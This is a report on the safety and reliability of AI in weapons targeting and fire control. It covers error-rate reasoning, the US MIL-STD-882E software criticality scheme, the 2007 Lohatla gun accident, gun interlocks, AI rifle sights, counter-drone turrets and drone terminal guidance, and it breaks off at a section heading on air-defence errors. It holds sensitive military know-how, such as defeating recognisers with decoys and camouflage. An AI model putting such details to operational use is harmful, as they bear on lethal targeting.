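# Safety and Reliability of AI in Weapons Targeting and Fire Control

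## How AI enters the use of weapons and how the risk is ranked

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find possible targets, to recommend which of them to attack and, in some weapons, to aim and fire. They also use it for many tasks unrelated to firing weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence (MoD) policy *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* covers language models for personnel departments and software for logistics planning, as well as image recognition in surveillance equipment. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) surveys a similar range, from office paperwork to swarms of munitions, and argues that a criticism of one such system often does not apply to another. A safety assessment of one system often does not apply to another either, because a program that releases missiles can do far more harm than one that fills in forms, even if their error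 rates are identical.

In this report, fire control means the equipment and software that track a target, compute the aim and govern when a weapon fires. An engagement is the act of firing on a particular target. A reliable system does what its designers specified nearly every time, but reliability is separate from safety. A gun that reliably hits whatever its camera has marked is still unsafe if the camera marks the wrong things.

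### From detection to firing

When a drone films a road along which an enemy may be moving missile launchers, eight steps lie between the first image and the aftermath of a strike: detect, track, identify, nominate, approve, aim, fire, and assess. In practice, the steps overlap. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), written by two Pentagon safety officials, describes the American version, the joint targeting cycle, as iterative, with steps that may run at the same time.

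Detection software establishes that something is there by comparing pixels or radar returns with the background and marking whatever stands out. Tracking links those marks over time, so that twenty sightings become one truck heading north. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) gives the example of G-BOSS, a US ground surveillance system that uses machine learning to detect people and vehicles in video and track them from frame to frame.

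Identification is harder because software has to assign the object to a type (truck, bus, launcher) and someone also has to determine whose it is. The system can produce a false positive, where it classifies something as a valid target when it isn't, or a false negative, where it misses a valid target, for example by classifying a launcher as a truck.

Target nomination proposes attacking the object, before anyone approves the attack. Software at this stage merges sources and ranks the results. The American company Palantir sells a platform called MetaConstellation that combines satellite, radar, acoustic and social-media data and runs recognition models on them. Wood and colleagues relay, with some caution, the company's claim that the platform also alerts users when conditions they have set are met. Other models recommend what to do. Green gives "engage or not to engage" as an example of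 what such a model might output.

Approval is the formal decision by a person with authority, who should check the target's identification, the legality of the attack and the likely harm to civilians. A decision-support system is software that sorts information and makes recommendations while a person formally decides. Under the US definition, an autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator, so no one approves each target.

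Aiming is mostly ballistics. The fire-control computer calculates where the target will be when the round arrives, which machines did long before machine learning. Machine learning is used at this stage in what Wood and colleagues call "last mile targeting", in which a drone that has lost the link to its operator homes in on the target by itself. At the moment of firing, software checks interlocks, for instance whether the weapon is pointing into a forbidden arc, and releases the shot. Assessment then compares images from before and after the strike to help a commander decide whether to strike again.

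An error at one stage of this chain carries into the later stages. The aiming calculation doesn't depend on whether the target was identified correctly, so when a bus is mistaken for a launcher, better aim makes it more likely that the bus is destroyed. If the assessment starts from the same wrong label, the strike is recorded as a success.

These steps use three broad kinds of software. Rule-based automation follows conditions that engineers wrote down, such as the speed and angle of descent that mark an incoming missile. It goes wrong when an object meets those conditions but isn't what the engineers meant to detect. Learned image recognition comes from a training program that adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the outputs match labelled pictures. The resulting model has no written description of a launcher, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it responds to. Language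 models are trained to continue text and are used to draft briefings and summarise intelligence. They can produce false sentences as fluently as true ones.

Learned systems are especially vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a model and those in which a force uses it. A recogniser that learned to identify launchers from summer photographs of desert roads may do badly in snow, and testing it on more summer photographs would not reveal the problem. Green lists several related causes of failure, including training sets that lack unusual scenarios, mislabelled data, and overfitting, where a model follows its examples so closely that it fails to generalise. The shift is usually accidental in civilian use, but an enemy in war has good reason to cause it deliberately, for example by draping a net over a launcher or building a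 plywood decoy, and to repeat whichever trick works.

### One per cent of a thousand

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, defines risk as a combination of the severity of a mishap and the probability that it will happen. US military engineers rank the two separately.

Applications also differ in how often they use the system, and the expected number of errors is the error rate multiplied by the number of uses. They differ in whether people can put the harm right afterwards, and in how long people have to catch an error before it does harm. A clerk may have a week, while an air-defence crew may have a few seconds. Errors may also occur together, because every copy of a program carries the same fault, whereas ten soldiers who misread a map will probably misread it in different ways. An enemy who looks for that fault and finds a way to fool one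 copy can probably fool the rest.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a force uses a piece of software 1,000 times, with a 1 per cent chance of error each time. The expected number of errors is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. If errors are independent, about 19 out of 20 batches of 1,000 uses will contain between four and sixteen errors, and the chance of no errors is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

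In drafting supply documents, the ten errors are wrong part numbers or quantities. A clerk catches some, the depot queries others, and the rest lead to a unit receiving the wrong filters, for example, and returning them. This causes days of delay and extra freight charges, but the harm can be greater if the unit urgently needed the filters it ordered.

Predicting aircraft maintenance is less simple because a missed fault can do much more harm than a false alarm. If nine of the ten errors are false alarms, mechanics ground nine aircraft and remove usable parts. The tenth error is a miss, and an aircraft flies with a failing component. Scheduled inspections and cockpit warnings may still catch the fault. If they do not, the harm from that one error can outweigh the harm from the other nine, and possibly everything the software ever saved.

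In target nomination, the ten errors are people or vehicles that should not be on the list. A reviewer checks the list before a strike and may have hours to do it, or much less. If reviewers catch nine of the ten errors, one mistaken strike goes ahead, but all ten go ahead if reviewers approve whatever they receive. Nobody can reverse the deaths, and the force may never learn that they were mistakes.

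For interceptors, the missiles that air-defence batteries fire at aircraft and other missiles, the ten errors are launches at things that posed no threat. Some may hit nothing, but others may hit a friendly jet with a crew of two or an airliner with hundreds aboard, and the battery's crew has only seconds to object to a launch. Ten errors of the opposite kind, failures to launch, would leave ten incoming missiles unopposed.

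The example overstates the software's reliability in two ways. It counts errors per nomination, but developers often measure false positives per object examined, and the two rates can differ greatly. If the launcher recogniser scans 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers, and finds all 100 but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it produces 999 false positives and 100 real finds. About nine in ten of its nominations are then wrong, although its error rate on ordinary vehicles is 1 per cent. This happens whenever targets are rare, and most military targets are rare compared with the civilian objects around them.

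Assuming that errors are independent also makes the system look safer than it is. A recogniser might never err in clear weather but err half the time in fog, with fog on one day in fifty. Its long-run error rate would be 0.5 × 0.02, again exactly 1 per cent. But a force that made all 1,000 uses on a single day should expect 500 errors if the day was foggy and none if it was clear. An average over past conditions is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on a particular day, especially when the enemy can choose the day.

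### How MIL-STD-882E ranks software

The Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since late 2025, sorts mishaps into four severity categories. A catastrophic mishap could cause a death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical mishap could cause permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put three or more people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. A marginal mishap could cause lost working days or a loss of at least $100,000, and a negligible mishap is anything less severe. The top category has no upper limit, so a mishap that kills one soldier gets the same severity rating as one that destroys a city.

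For hardware, engineers combine severity with one of six probability levels, from frequent to eliminated, to rank the risk as high, serious, medium or low. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), which sets rules for a US Air Force test centre and not for weapons in the field, puts one failure in 100 cycles, the same rate as the illustrative 1 per cent, in the "occasional" band. On the Pentagon's matrix, an occasional mishap is a high risk if it is catastrophic and a low one if it is negligible. The test centre's rules add that a probability has no meaning without a stated period of exposure. Over the full thousand uses, the error happens about ten times, which fits the standard's wording for "probable", and even a negligible mishap is then a medium risk.

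The Department of Defense treats software differently, holding that the failure probability of a single software function is difficult to determine at best and cannot be based on historical data. Developers can measure the error rate of learned software on test images, but that rate is much less useful for estimating failures in the field when the images there differ from the test set, a problem called distribution shift. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), the UK's regulator for military flying, accepts attempts to quantify the risk from AI only if the safety case states their uncertainty.

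In place of probability, then, the American standard uses the degree of control that software has over a hazard. There are five software control categories:

1. Autonomous: the software controls hazardous equipment, and nobody and nothing has a planned opportunity to detect an error and step in.
2. Semi-autonomous: the software controls the equipment, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. Displays that call for an immediate, predetermined action by an operator also belong here.
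3. Redundant fault tolerant: the software issues a command that a person or another controller must complete, or supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions. In both cases the system must include redundant, independent protections against each hazard.
4. Influential: the software supplies safety-related information to an operator, who does not have to act on it to avoid a mishap.
5. No safety impact.

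Crossing the category with the severity gives a software criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 demands the most work.

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

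The index sets a "level of rigor", which is the analysis and testing that the development programme must do. At index 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires neither analysis nor testing. If a programme skips the work at index 1, the programme manager must record a high risk and then either pay for the missing analysis or ask the responsible authority to accept the risk formally.

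### The same recogniser in two roles

In its first role, the launcher recogniser sits in a drone that circles over the road and dives on what it recognises, and nobody can call off the dive. The function is in category 1 and its severity is catastrophic, so its index is 1. If the designers add an abort button and enough time to press it, the function moves to category 2, but the index is still 1.

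In its second role, the recogniser runs the same code but draws boxes around trucks on an analyst's screen. If the analyst is compiling a weekly traffic count, category 4 or 5 seems right. If the analyst is choosing targets for missiles, the category depends on whether the information is "safety-related" or "safety-critical". Category 4 covers safety-related information, a term that the Department of Defense reserves for marginal and negligible consequences. Information that could lead to a death is safety-critical, which points to category 3. Nagy and Sivapragasam, US Navy safety engineers, take this stricter reading in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (2021). They treat category 3 as the best rank available for software that supplies safety-critical information about a catastrophic hazard. As an adviser, the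 recogniser therefore gets index 2, one step below the trigger. A programme office that persuaded its reviewers to accept category 4 would get index 3.

This one step removes the code analysis, which is the main obstacle for learned software. Traditional methods check, for example, that each condition in a program's branching logic can affect the result by itself. A neural network's behaviour is determined by learned numbers, and it has little branching logic to check. Testing every possible input is infeasible even for small networks. Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that the full set of tasks at index 1 would probably be impossible to complete for a learned function. They advise redesigning the system around the function until the function qualifies for category 3.

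The paper applies this to a fictional case in which two robots carry hazardous packages to one recipient. Satellite navigation guides the robots most of the way. At a set distance, a separate switching function hands over to an image-recognition network, which must find the right person among passers-by who may look very similar in profile. Delivery to the wrong person counts as catastrophic. The paper calls the network a "seeker", the usual word for the part of a missile that homes on its target, which makes the comparison with a guided missile obvious.

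The advice is sound engineering if the added checks are independent of the network, as a second sensor that works on a different principle would be. But it also gives every programme a strong incentive to describe its system as merely informing a human, and the paperwork for that description is much easier to produce than a second sensor.

### Whether a newer edition deals with machine learning

GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), an entry in a commercial catalogue of engineering standards, lists the amendment of 27 September 2023 as the current edition. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex still based its May 2026 rules on it, with the same five control categories. The additions that DeLuca and Vega describe in Change 1 all concern civilian harm. They define it and create a duty to identify requirements for reducing it and pass those requirements on to contractors. These additions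 are relevant to targeting, but they do not give engineers a method for examining a neural network.

The Air Force drafted a full successor, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021. Its cover letter, which Green quotes, said that software safety analysis had long assumed deterministic software and called the existing guidance on machine learning "woefully lacking". The draft had a place for a separate AI criticality matrix, which was still unfinished. The Pentagon then set up a working group to decide whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt a civilian one. DeLuca and Vega reported in *MIL-STD-882E* (October 2024) that the group's technical team had found 62 gaps, and that 882F would go ahead only if the group recommended it and a higher council agreed.

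Local guidance covers some of what the standard leaves out. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) adds advice on autonomy and machine learning, and programmes may depart from it if they record their reasons. Bruce Nagy has drawn up fourteen tasks for learned functions, which Green says run from requirements to testing. In the Army, Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (2024) describes current safety requirements as "likely not adapted" to AI. Mutuel's office, which certifies aviation and missile equipment, ranks AI on its own scale, which runs from helping with a person's decisions, through teamwork, to making decisions that people can override and finally decisions that they cannot. The office expects to receive applications for every level except the last.

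### Advice that people always follow

All these schemes rank software by its formal role in the system. The chance of a mistaken strike on a nominated target is the chance that the nomination is wrong, multiplied by the chance that the reviewer approves a wrong nomination. The control category reflects who must complete the command and does not measure the second factor. If reviewers approve everything, that factor is 1, and software that nominates targets determines the outcome as fully as software that fires the weapon, but it is ranked lower and analyzed less. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, pushes the factor toward 1.

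Parts of the American rules limit how much a human check can count towards reducing risk. The Department of Defense ranks ways of reducing risk, with removing the hazard at the top and procedures, such as telling analysts to look twice, and training at the bottom. It advises against relying on procedures and training alone where a mishap could be catastrophic or critical. Safety staff at the Arnold Engineering Development Complex assume that the probability of human error in safety-critical work is between 0.001 and 0.1, and where a person is a main safeguard they allow no probability rating better than "occasional". The department's risk matrix rates an occasional catastrophe as high risk, the top level. By that reasoning, a system that depended on an attentive human to prevent wrongful deaths would always be rated high risk, however good the human was.

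Even those numbers may understate errors in target review, since they describe how often people err in general. A reviewer who sees only the cropped image and the label "launcher" has almost no basis for contradicting the machine, and so will tend to err when it does. Mutuel favours a method that can at least account for this. In system-theoretic process analysis, analysts map every controller, human or machine, and examine how each command could cause harm: by not being given, by being given, by coming too early or too late, or by lasting too long or stopping too soon. An approval based on a wrong label then counts as a hazard even though no component has failed and the operator has followed the procedure. Mutuel describes the method as an avenue, not a complete solution.

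## Guns and drones that aim for themselves

A gun that turns the wrong way or a small drone that dives on the wrong truck usually kills or injures a few people. A single death puts an accident in the top category of the American severity scale, but an error in a missile battery or a list of hundreds of targets can do far more harm. One of the worst accidents with a self-aiming gun happened during training in South Africa, and the press blamed the gun's computer before anyone had examined it.

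### The accident at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, a South African air-defence battery was firing at ground targets at the Lohatla Combat Training Centre in the Northern Cape. Eight Oerlikon 35-millimetre anti-aircraft guns, each with two barrels and a crew of four, stood in a line 20 metres apart, facing the same way. It was the battery's first day with live ammunition. The gun at the right-hand end stopped firing, and technicians repaired it while the others continued, which the defence minister called a normal drill (Lekota, 2007, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*). When the crew started firing again, the gun swung all the way to the left and pointed along the line of the other seven. One barrel then fired 15 to 20 shots, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

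Early press accounts were more dramatic. Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) described a "computerised" gun that fired hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty. Later accounts also differ on how long the burst lasted. Lekota's published statement puts it at under a second, but Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) quotes him as saying one-eighth of a second. Fifteen shots in that time would be 7,200 a minute, far more than one barrel of such a gun can fire.

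The gun had a computer but no machine learning, and its crew could run it in two modes. In electric mode, the computer keeps the barrel within boundaries the crew sets in advance. In manual mode, the crew sights the gun on the target and clamps the barrel in place. All eight crews were using manual mode that day, so the boundaries did not apply and the clamp was supposed to hold the barrel still. Lekota did not tell parliament how a clamped barrel could swing.

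A board of inquiry led by a retired general, Johan Jooste, found a mechanical cause. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that the connection between the hand-drive selector and the gearbox that turns the gun sideways had broken. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board recommended a redesign and new tests before the army accepted the guns again. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the police also blamed a mechanical error and ruled out negligence and a software fault.

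Richard Young, an electronics engineer whose company had worked on upgrades for the army's air-defence guns in the 1990s, had suspected a different cause. He told ITWeb soon after the accident that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials. The testers had put up a steel pole on each side of it with a rope between them, and the gun eventually knocked the poles down. Young had also heard that Oerlikon had warned against fully automatic control of this model. South Africa automated its guns anyway, and did so without the manufacturer's help because it was under an arms embargo. Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) quotes Jim O'Halloran of *Jane's Land-Based Air Defence*, who disagreed with Young and said the accident was "not a robot gone out of control". O'Halloran guessed that a shell had jammed in the breech,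 which was not what the board found either.

The physical evidence favours the board. Sheared pins in a fifth of the fleet are hard to dismiss, whereas Young was recalling trials from a decade earlier. But outsiders could not check how the investigators had ruled out software, because the army did not release the full report. Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report* records an opposition party's demand for its release after a later defence minister confirmed it was complete.

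After the finding was released, Young made a different criticism, which applies whether or not the software was at fault. His information suggested that nobody had fitted the gun's end-stops, which would have kept it from turning outside a set arc and disconnected its electrical and hydraulic systems. With end-stops in place, either a broken pin or a faulty program would have left the gun stuck at the edge of its arc, still pointing down the range.

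### Stops and no-fire sectors

An end-stop is one kind of interlock, a device that blocks an action unless some condition holds. On a gun mount, interlocks limit where the barrel can point and when the weapon can fire. Lea and Green (2025), in engineering slides on mounting guns aboard vessels, call for no-go zones, no-fire zones and a mechanical hard stop. The barrel cannot enter a no-go zone, usually because it would strike part of the vessel. It can pass through a no-fire zone, but the weapon will not fire there.

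The better designs use two layers that fail in different ways. *MIL-F-85668(AS)*, a US military specification, requires electrical stops that cut power to a turret's drive at 109.5 degrees to either side of straight ahead, and metal stops at 110 degrees. Even with the permitted manufacturing tolerances, the two are at least a quarter of a degree apart. The turret therefore touches the metal stop only if the electrical one fails, and the metal stop then halts it.

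Navies have limited firing in a similar way since long before computers. A cam, a piece of metal cut to match the outline of the ship, follows the gun's movement and interrupts firing whenever the barrel points at the ship's own structure. *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery* requires crews to check that both the mechanical and the electrical firing circuits break as the gun leaves the safe zone. It cites "numerous casualties" aboard ships that had shot into their own superstructure as a warning about badly aligned stops. Cams still need inspection, though they are much easier to inspect than neural networks.

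Newer mounts often keep the limits in a data file. CROWS is an American weapon station that a gunner operates remotely from inside a vehicle. According to a 2010 presentation to NDIA, a US defence industry association, the programme office maps the no-traverse and no-fire zones for each vehicle, and the gunner can override some of them. A file is easier to update than a block of steel when a crew bolts on a new antenna. But a mistake in the file, or in the program that reads it, removes the protection unless there is also a limit that works independently of that software.

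Even a perfect interlock responds only to the direction of the barrel. It can keep a gun from hitting the next gun in the line, but it can't distinguish a launcher from a bus when both are inside the permitted arc. On a moving vehicle, the arc turns with the vehicle, so friendly soldiers who were outside it may end up inside. A turret that defends against drones from every direction needs a very wide arc, so the stops protect little beyond its own mount and perhaps nearby rooftops. A drone has no mount, so any boundary on where it may strike has to be in its software.

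### A sight with a soldier behind it

SMASH, a rifle sight from the Israeli company Smart Shooter, automates only the timing of the shot. Image processing picks out a possible target in the sight's field of view and draws a box around it (Wasserbly, 2023, *Smart Shooter supplying more SMASH 2000L rifle-mounted C-sUAS systems*). The soldier selects the target and locks on with a switch on the front of the rifle. The weapon then fires only when the sight is aligned to hit, allowing for the target's movement. The tracking uses computer vision and AI, according to a company executive (Schogol, 2026, *Army orders rifle-mounted smart scopes to down small drones*).

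British troops have about 500 of the X4 version. In Forces News' *New intelligent sighting system lets British forces SMASH aerial drones*, an RAF Regiment officer says a trained user has up to an 80 per cent chance of hitting a drone with the first round, compared with zero with a conventional sight. In a two-day Dutch army trial in the Austrian mountains, soldiers hit all 67 drone targets with up to three rounds each, at ranges of up to 200 metres, according to a company announcement in Mönch's *High-Altitude Trials Score 100% Success*.

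The two results are consistent. If each round has an 80 per cent chance of hitting and the rounds are independent, all three miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent of the time, and the chance of 67 straight successes is 0.992⁶⁷, or about 58 per cent. A somewhat worse sight could also have produced the Dutch result. If the true failure rate were 4 per cent, testers would still see 67 straight successes in about one of every fifteen such trials.

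Both figures measure aim, not how often the sight marks a bird as a target or how often a soldier shoots down a friendly drone. With this design, shooting a friendly drone is the soldier's error, but the sight makes the consequences worse because a soldier who picks the wrong drone now usually hits it. The sight also works on ground targets, where the wrong target may be a person. The sight itself typically fails by withholding a shot the soldier needs, which could be fatal when an attack drone is closing in. Still, a person has looked at the target and is holding the trigger when the weapon fires, and the rifle points only where that person aims it.

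### A turret that searches for itself

Ukraine's Sky Sentinel automates the search for targets as well as the aiming. It is a heavy machine gun on a turret that rotates 360 degrees, built to shoot down the Shahed attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. According to Kabachynskyi's *AI-Powered Turret That Hunts Russian Missiles and Drones*, published by a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, the turret uses radar data to detect a target, lock on, track it, calculate the shot and fire "all on its own". DroneXL (2025) describes "minimal human involvement" and software that detects, tracks and aims, which leaves room for a person to give the order to fire. Under the US definition, the turret is an autonomous weapon system if it fires without a person's order for each target, but not otherwise.

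Few results have been published. Kabachynskyi reports that one prototype shot down four Shaheds and that the turret hit targets a fifth the size of a Shahed in field tests, but does not say how many attempts were made. DroneXL cites a military officer's count of at least six drones shot down. The turret has nonetheless moved beyond prototypes. UNITED24's *Sky Sentinel Fundraiser Completed* (2026) reports that the government's donation platform raised $3.3 million for 22 turrets, or $150,000 each. By August, UNITED24 (2026) had delivered five to a battalion in the Sumy region, and one was already on combat duty.

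An American competitor, Allen Control Systems, has a clearer but short test record. Unmanned Airspace's *Allen Control Systems’ Bullfrog defeats drone swarm during US Army test* reports the company's claim that its Bullfrog turret destroyed all seven drones within range at a US Army exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in early 2025. Seven drones is a small sample, and a turret that missed one drone in three would still hit all seven about 6 per cent of the time. In its own statement, the company listed switching between targets and working in low light, both essential against a swarm at night, as things to improve.

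None of these results includes a false positive rate. Sky Sentinel's engineers say that it has to distinguish a bird from a Shahed. Firing at a bird wastes some ammunition, but firing at a friendly helicopter could kill its crew. As with the launcher recogniser, the risk of false alarms depends heavily on how rare real targets are. Ukraine has closed its airspace to civilian flights, so a large object flying towards a city at night is probably hostile. If the same turret were beside a busy airport, most of the objects it detected would be ones it must not shoot.

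The engineers worried most about mechanical faults, which should also have been the main worry at Lohatla. Kabachynskyi quotes the lead engineer on "play", or slack between moving parts, and reports that a shift of one millimetre can put a shot dozens of metres off at range. The team can find and remove slack in a single prototype, but finds this harder in mass production. A test of the prototype is therefore weak evidence about mass-produced turrets, even if they run the same software.

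### The last few hundred metres

Jamming made Ukraine's small attack drones dependent on AI. A pilot flies a first-person-view (FPV) drone by watching its camera feed, and radio noise can cut the video link just as the drone nears its target. Terminal guidance takes over the steering for the last stretch. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates the large-scale use of terminal guidance to 2025 on FPV drones and 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. The Institute for the Study of War reported in 2025 that Russian developers had begun serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes on a target after an operator has chosen it.

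The pilot finds a target on the video and marks it. Onboard software stores how that patch of the image looks, searches each new frame for the closest match and steers to keep the match in the centre. Because the camera and the processor are both on the drone, it can keep tracking and steering after the radio link fails. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, Pavlov and Hunder (2025) interviewed a pilot, call sign Mex, who had struck what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and said that his team "simply could not hit it" without the guidance. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* concludes that the systems now in use typically do not find, select and engage targets independently.

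Reported hit rates suggest a large improvement, but nobody measured them under the same conditions:

- Without guidance, an unnamed Ukrainian official put the hit rate of manually flown drones at 30 to 50 per cent in 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. This is the older baseline that later figures have to be set against.
- With guidance, a Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones credited one model, the Hornet, with a success rate above 80 per cent, as Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reported in 2026.
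- Also in 2026, UNITED24 Media cited data that AI-assisted targeting makes inexperienced operators up to four times more effective.

The Hornet is a different aircraft from the drones in the 2024 estimate and flies different missions. The fourfold gain, if it refers to hits, is possible only for operators who had been hitting less than a quarter of the time. It is also unclear which drones each source counts. A rate per drone that locked on is much higher than a rate per drone launched, because it leaves out those that jamming brought down on the way. A drone that can finish its attack without a radio link should hit more often under jamming, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

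All these rates measure how often the drone reached the thing it was tracking, which may not have been the intended target. The target may pass behind trees or smoke, or a vehicle may turn and show the camera a different side. The software then either loses its lock or switches to the next best match, which may be another vehicle. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with a vehicle driving over uneven ground. Good tracking also doesn't protect against decoys, because the software will follow a plywood launcher if the pilot marks one.

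Some systems also carry a recogniser trained on types of vehicle. Mex told Pavlov and Hunder that his system has a memory of motorcycles, cars "and so on", and that when he sets a point during the approach, two or three kilometres from a car, the system adjusts to the car. This helps when the point is slightly off, but the software then makes part of the choice of target. If two cars are close together, it may choose the one the pilot didn't mean.

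Camouflage defeats the recogniser earlier, by preventing it from finding a target to lock onto. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are all camouflaged. This is one developer's estimate, not a test result, but he sells such drones and has little reason to understate their performance. He considers autonomous targeting effective in massive offensives, where vehicles move in the open, and his company is working to reduce how much the operator has to do.

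For now, Aero Center's drones strike only on an operator's command. Matviyuk says the operator is there "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow", a danger that comes from striking the wrong target, not from overlooking a real one. Every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it also leaves the final decision to a person. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), a Ukrainian news agency report from September, likewise describes the technology as unable to fully replace the operator.

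The protection has a gap in the terminal phase, which UNITED24 Media puts at the final several hundred metres. A drone flying at, say, 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, and if the link is down, the operator can't call it off when a child runs into the road. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and it may be in the air for longer, but it doesn't switch to a different car on the way, as the drone might.

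### A cheap miss and a costly hit

Amir (2026), in *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500*, describes the Vyriy 15, a drone in the $500 class with AI terminal guidance that reportedly hit Russian logistics 110 kilometres away. If 40 per cent of these drones hit, each hit costs $1,250, and if 80 per cent do, it costs $625. Even if only one in ten hits, the cost per hit is $5,000, which is a good price for a military truck. Waiting a year for better software would also mean more deaths on the side that waits. The argument that more failures are acceptable in cheap weapons is therefore sound when the failures are misses.

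A drone's low price limits the loss when it hits nothing, but not when a false positive leads it to hit the wrong target. A $500 drone that mistakes a family's van for a military vehicle can kill the family as surely as a missile that costs a thousand times as much. The low price also increases the danger, because it leads armies to use far more of these weapons. Ukraine was making 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, and StrategyPage's *Record Ukrainian Drone Attacks In June* (2026) reports more than 200,000 Russian targets hit in a single month. Many of those attacks involved no AI, and wartime counts are hard to check. But at that scale, a force could hit the right target 99.9 per cent of the time and still make 200 mistaken strikes a month.

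A fair assessment of terminal guidance has to compare it with the alternatives. Human pilots also misidentify vehicles, unguided shells land well away from their targets, and a jammed drone falls with its explosives wherever it is. Terminal guidance could reduce the number of bystanders killed for each military target destroyed. To find out, a force would have to count mistaken hits as carefully as successful ones. This is difficult because terminal guidance is most useful when the video link has failed, so the pilot may never see what the drone struck unless another drone is watching.

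The risk of false positives also depends on location. Few civilians remain near the trenches, and most vehicles there are military. Axe describes fixed-wing drones with AI targeting that have been attacking supply convoys since spring 2026, in a zone that reaches about 150 miles from the contested ground. False positives are more likely in that zone because civilians also use the roads, often in the same kinds of vans.

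### The American push for numbers

The United States now wants cheap drones in similar quantities. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, modelled on Ukraine's example, to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial operating capability. Its approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), which means making the enemy spend more on defence than the attack costs, or more on the attack than it costs to stop. This measure rewards cheap hits but does not account for mistaken ones, so it will be up to the command's safety staff to include them.

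Hegseth has also tried to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, describes a September memo that makes one task force the repository for hazard assessments and approved safety measures, so that each service doesn't have to start its review from scratch. The memo also orders a single process to cut the time needed for software authorisations for tested systems from months to days or weeks. Sharing hazard assessments could also improve safety, since the Army would learn of a fault that the Marines find in a turret, but any error in a shared assessment would spread just as widely.

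A corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, requires officials to record any delay or denial of their counter-drone requests as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. A base without defences may lose people to a drone that an approved weapon would have stopped. But officials must record even a well-founded refusal as a risk, which gives reviewers a reason to approve requests. Much of the policy concerns bases and infrastructure inside the United States, where, unlike in Ukraine, most flying objects are birds, hobbyists' drones or aircraft with people on board. Some counter-drone equipment only jams radio signals, and a mistake with it may do little harm. Before approving a gun that aims itself, a reviewer would want to know how often it locks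 onto something harmless, but the published trials of SMASH, Sky Sentinel and Bullfrog do not give that number.

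## Air-defence errors: Patriot in 2003 and two Aegis ships

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, batteries of Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the error rate was roughly one shootdown for every 20,500 sorties. Two American cruisers have made similar mistakes with Aegis, a combat system that links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. The USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, and the USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter in 2024.

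These systems all ran on rules that engineers had written, not on machine learning, and a person could at least in principle have stopped each launch. The cases still help in judging learned systems because official investigators reconstructed several of them in detail, the Vincennes case almost second by second.

### Why armed forces automated air defence first

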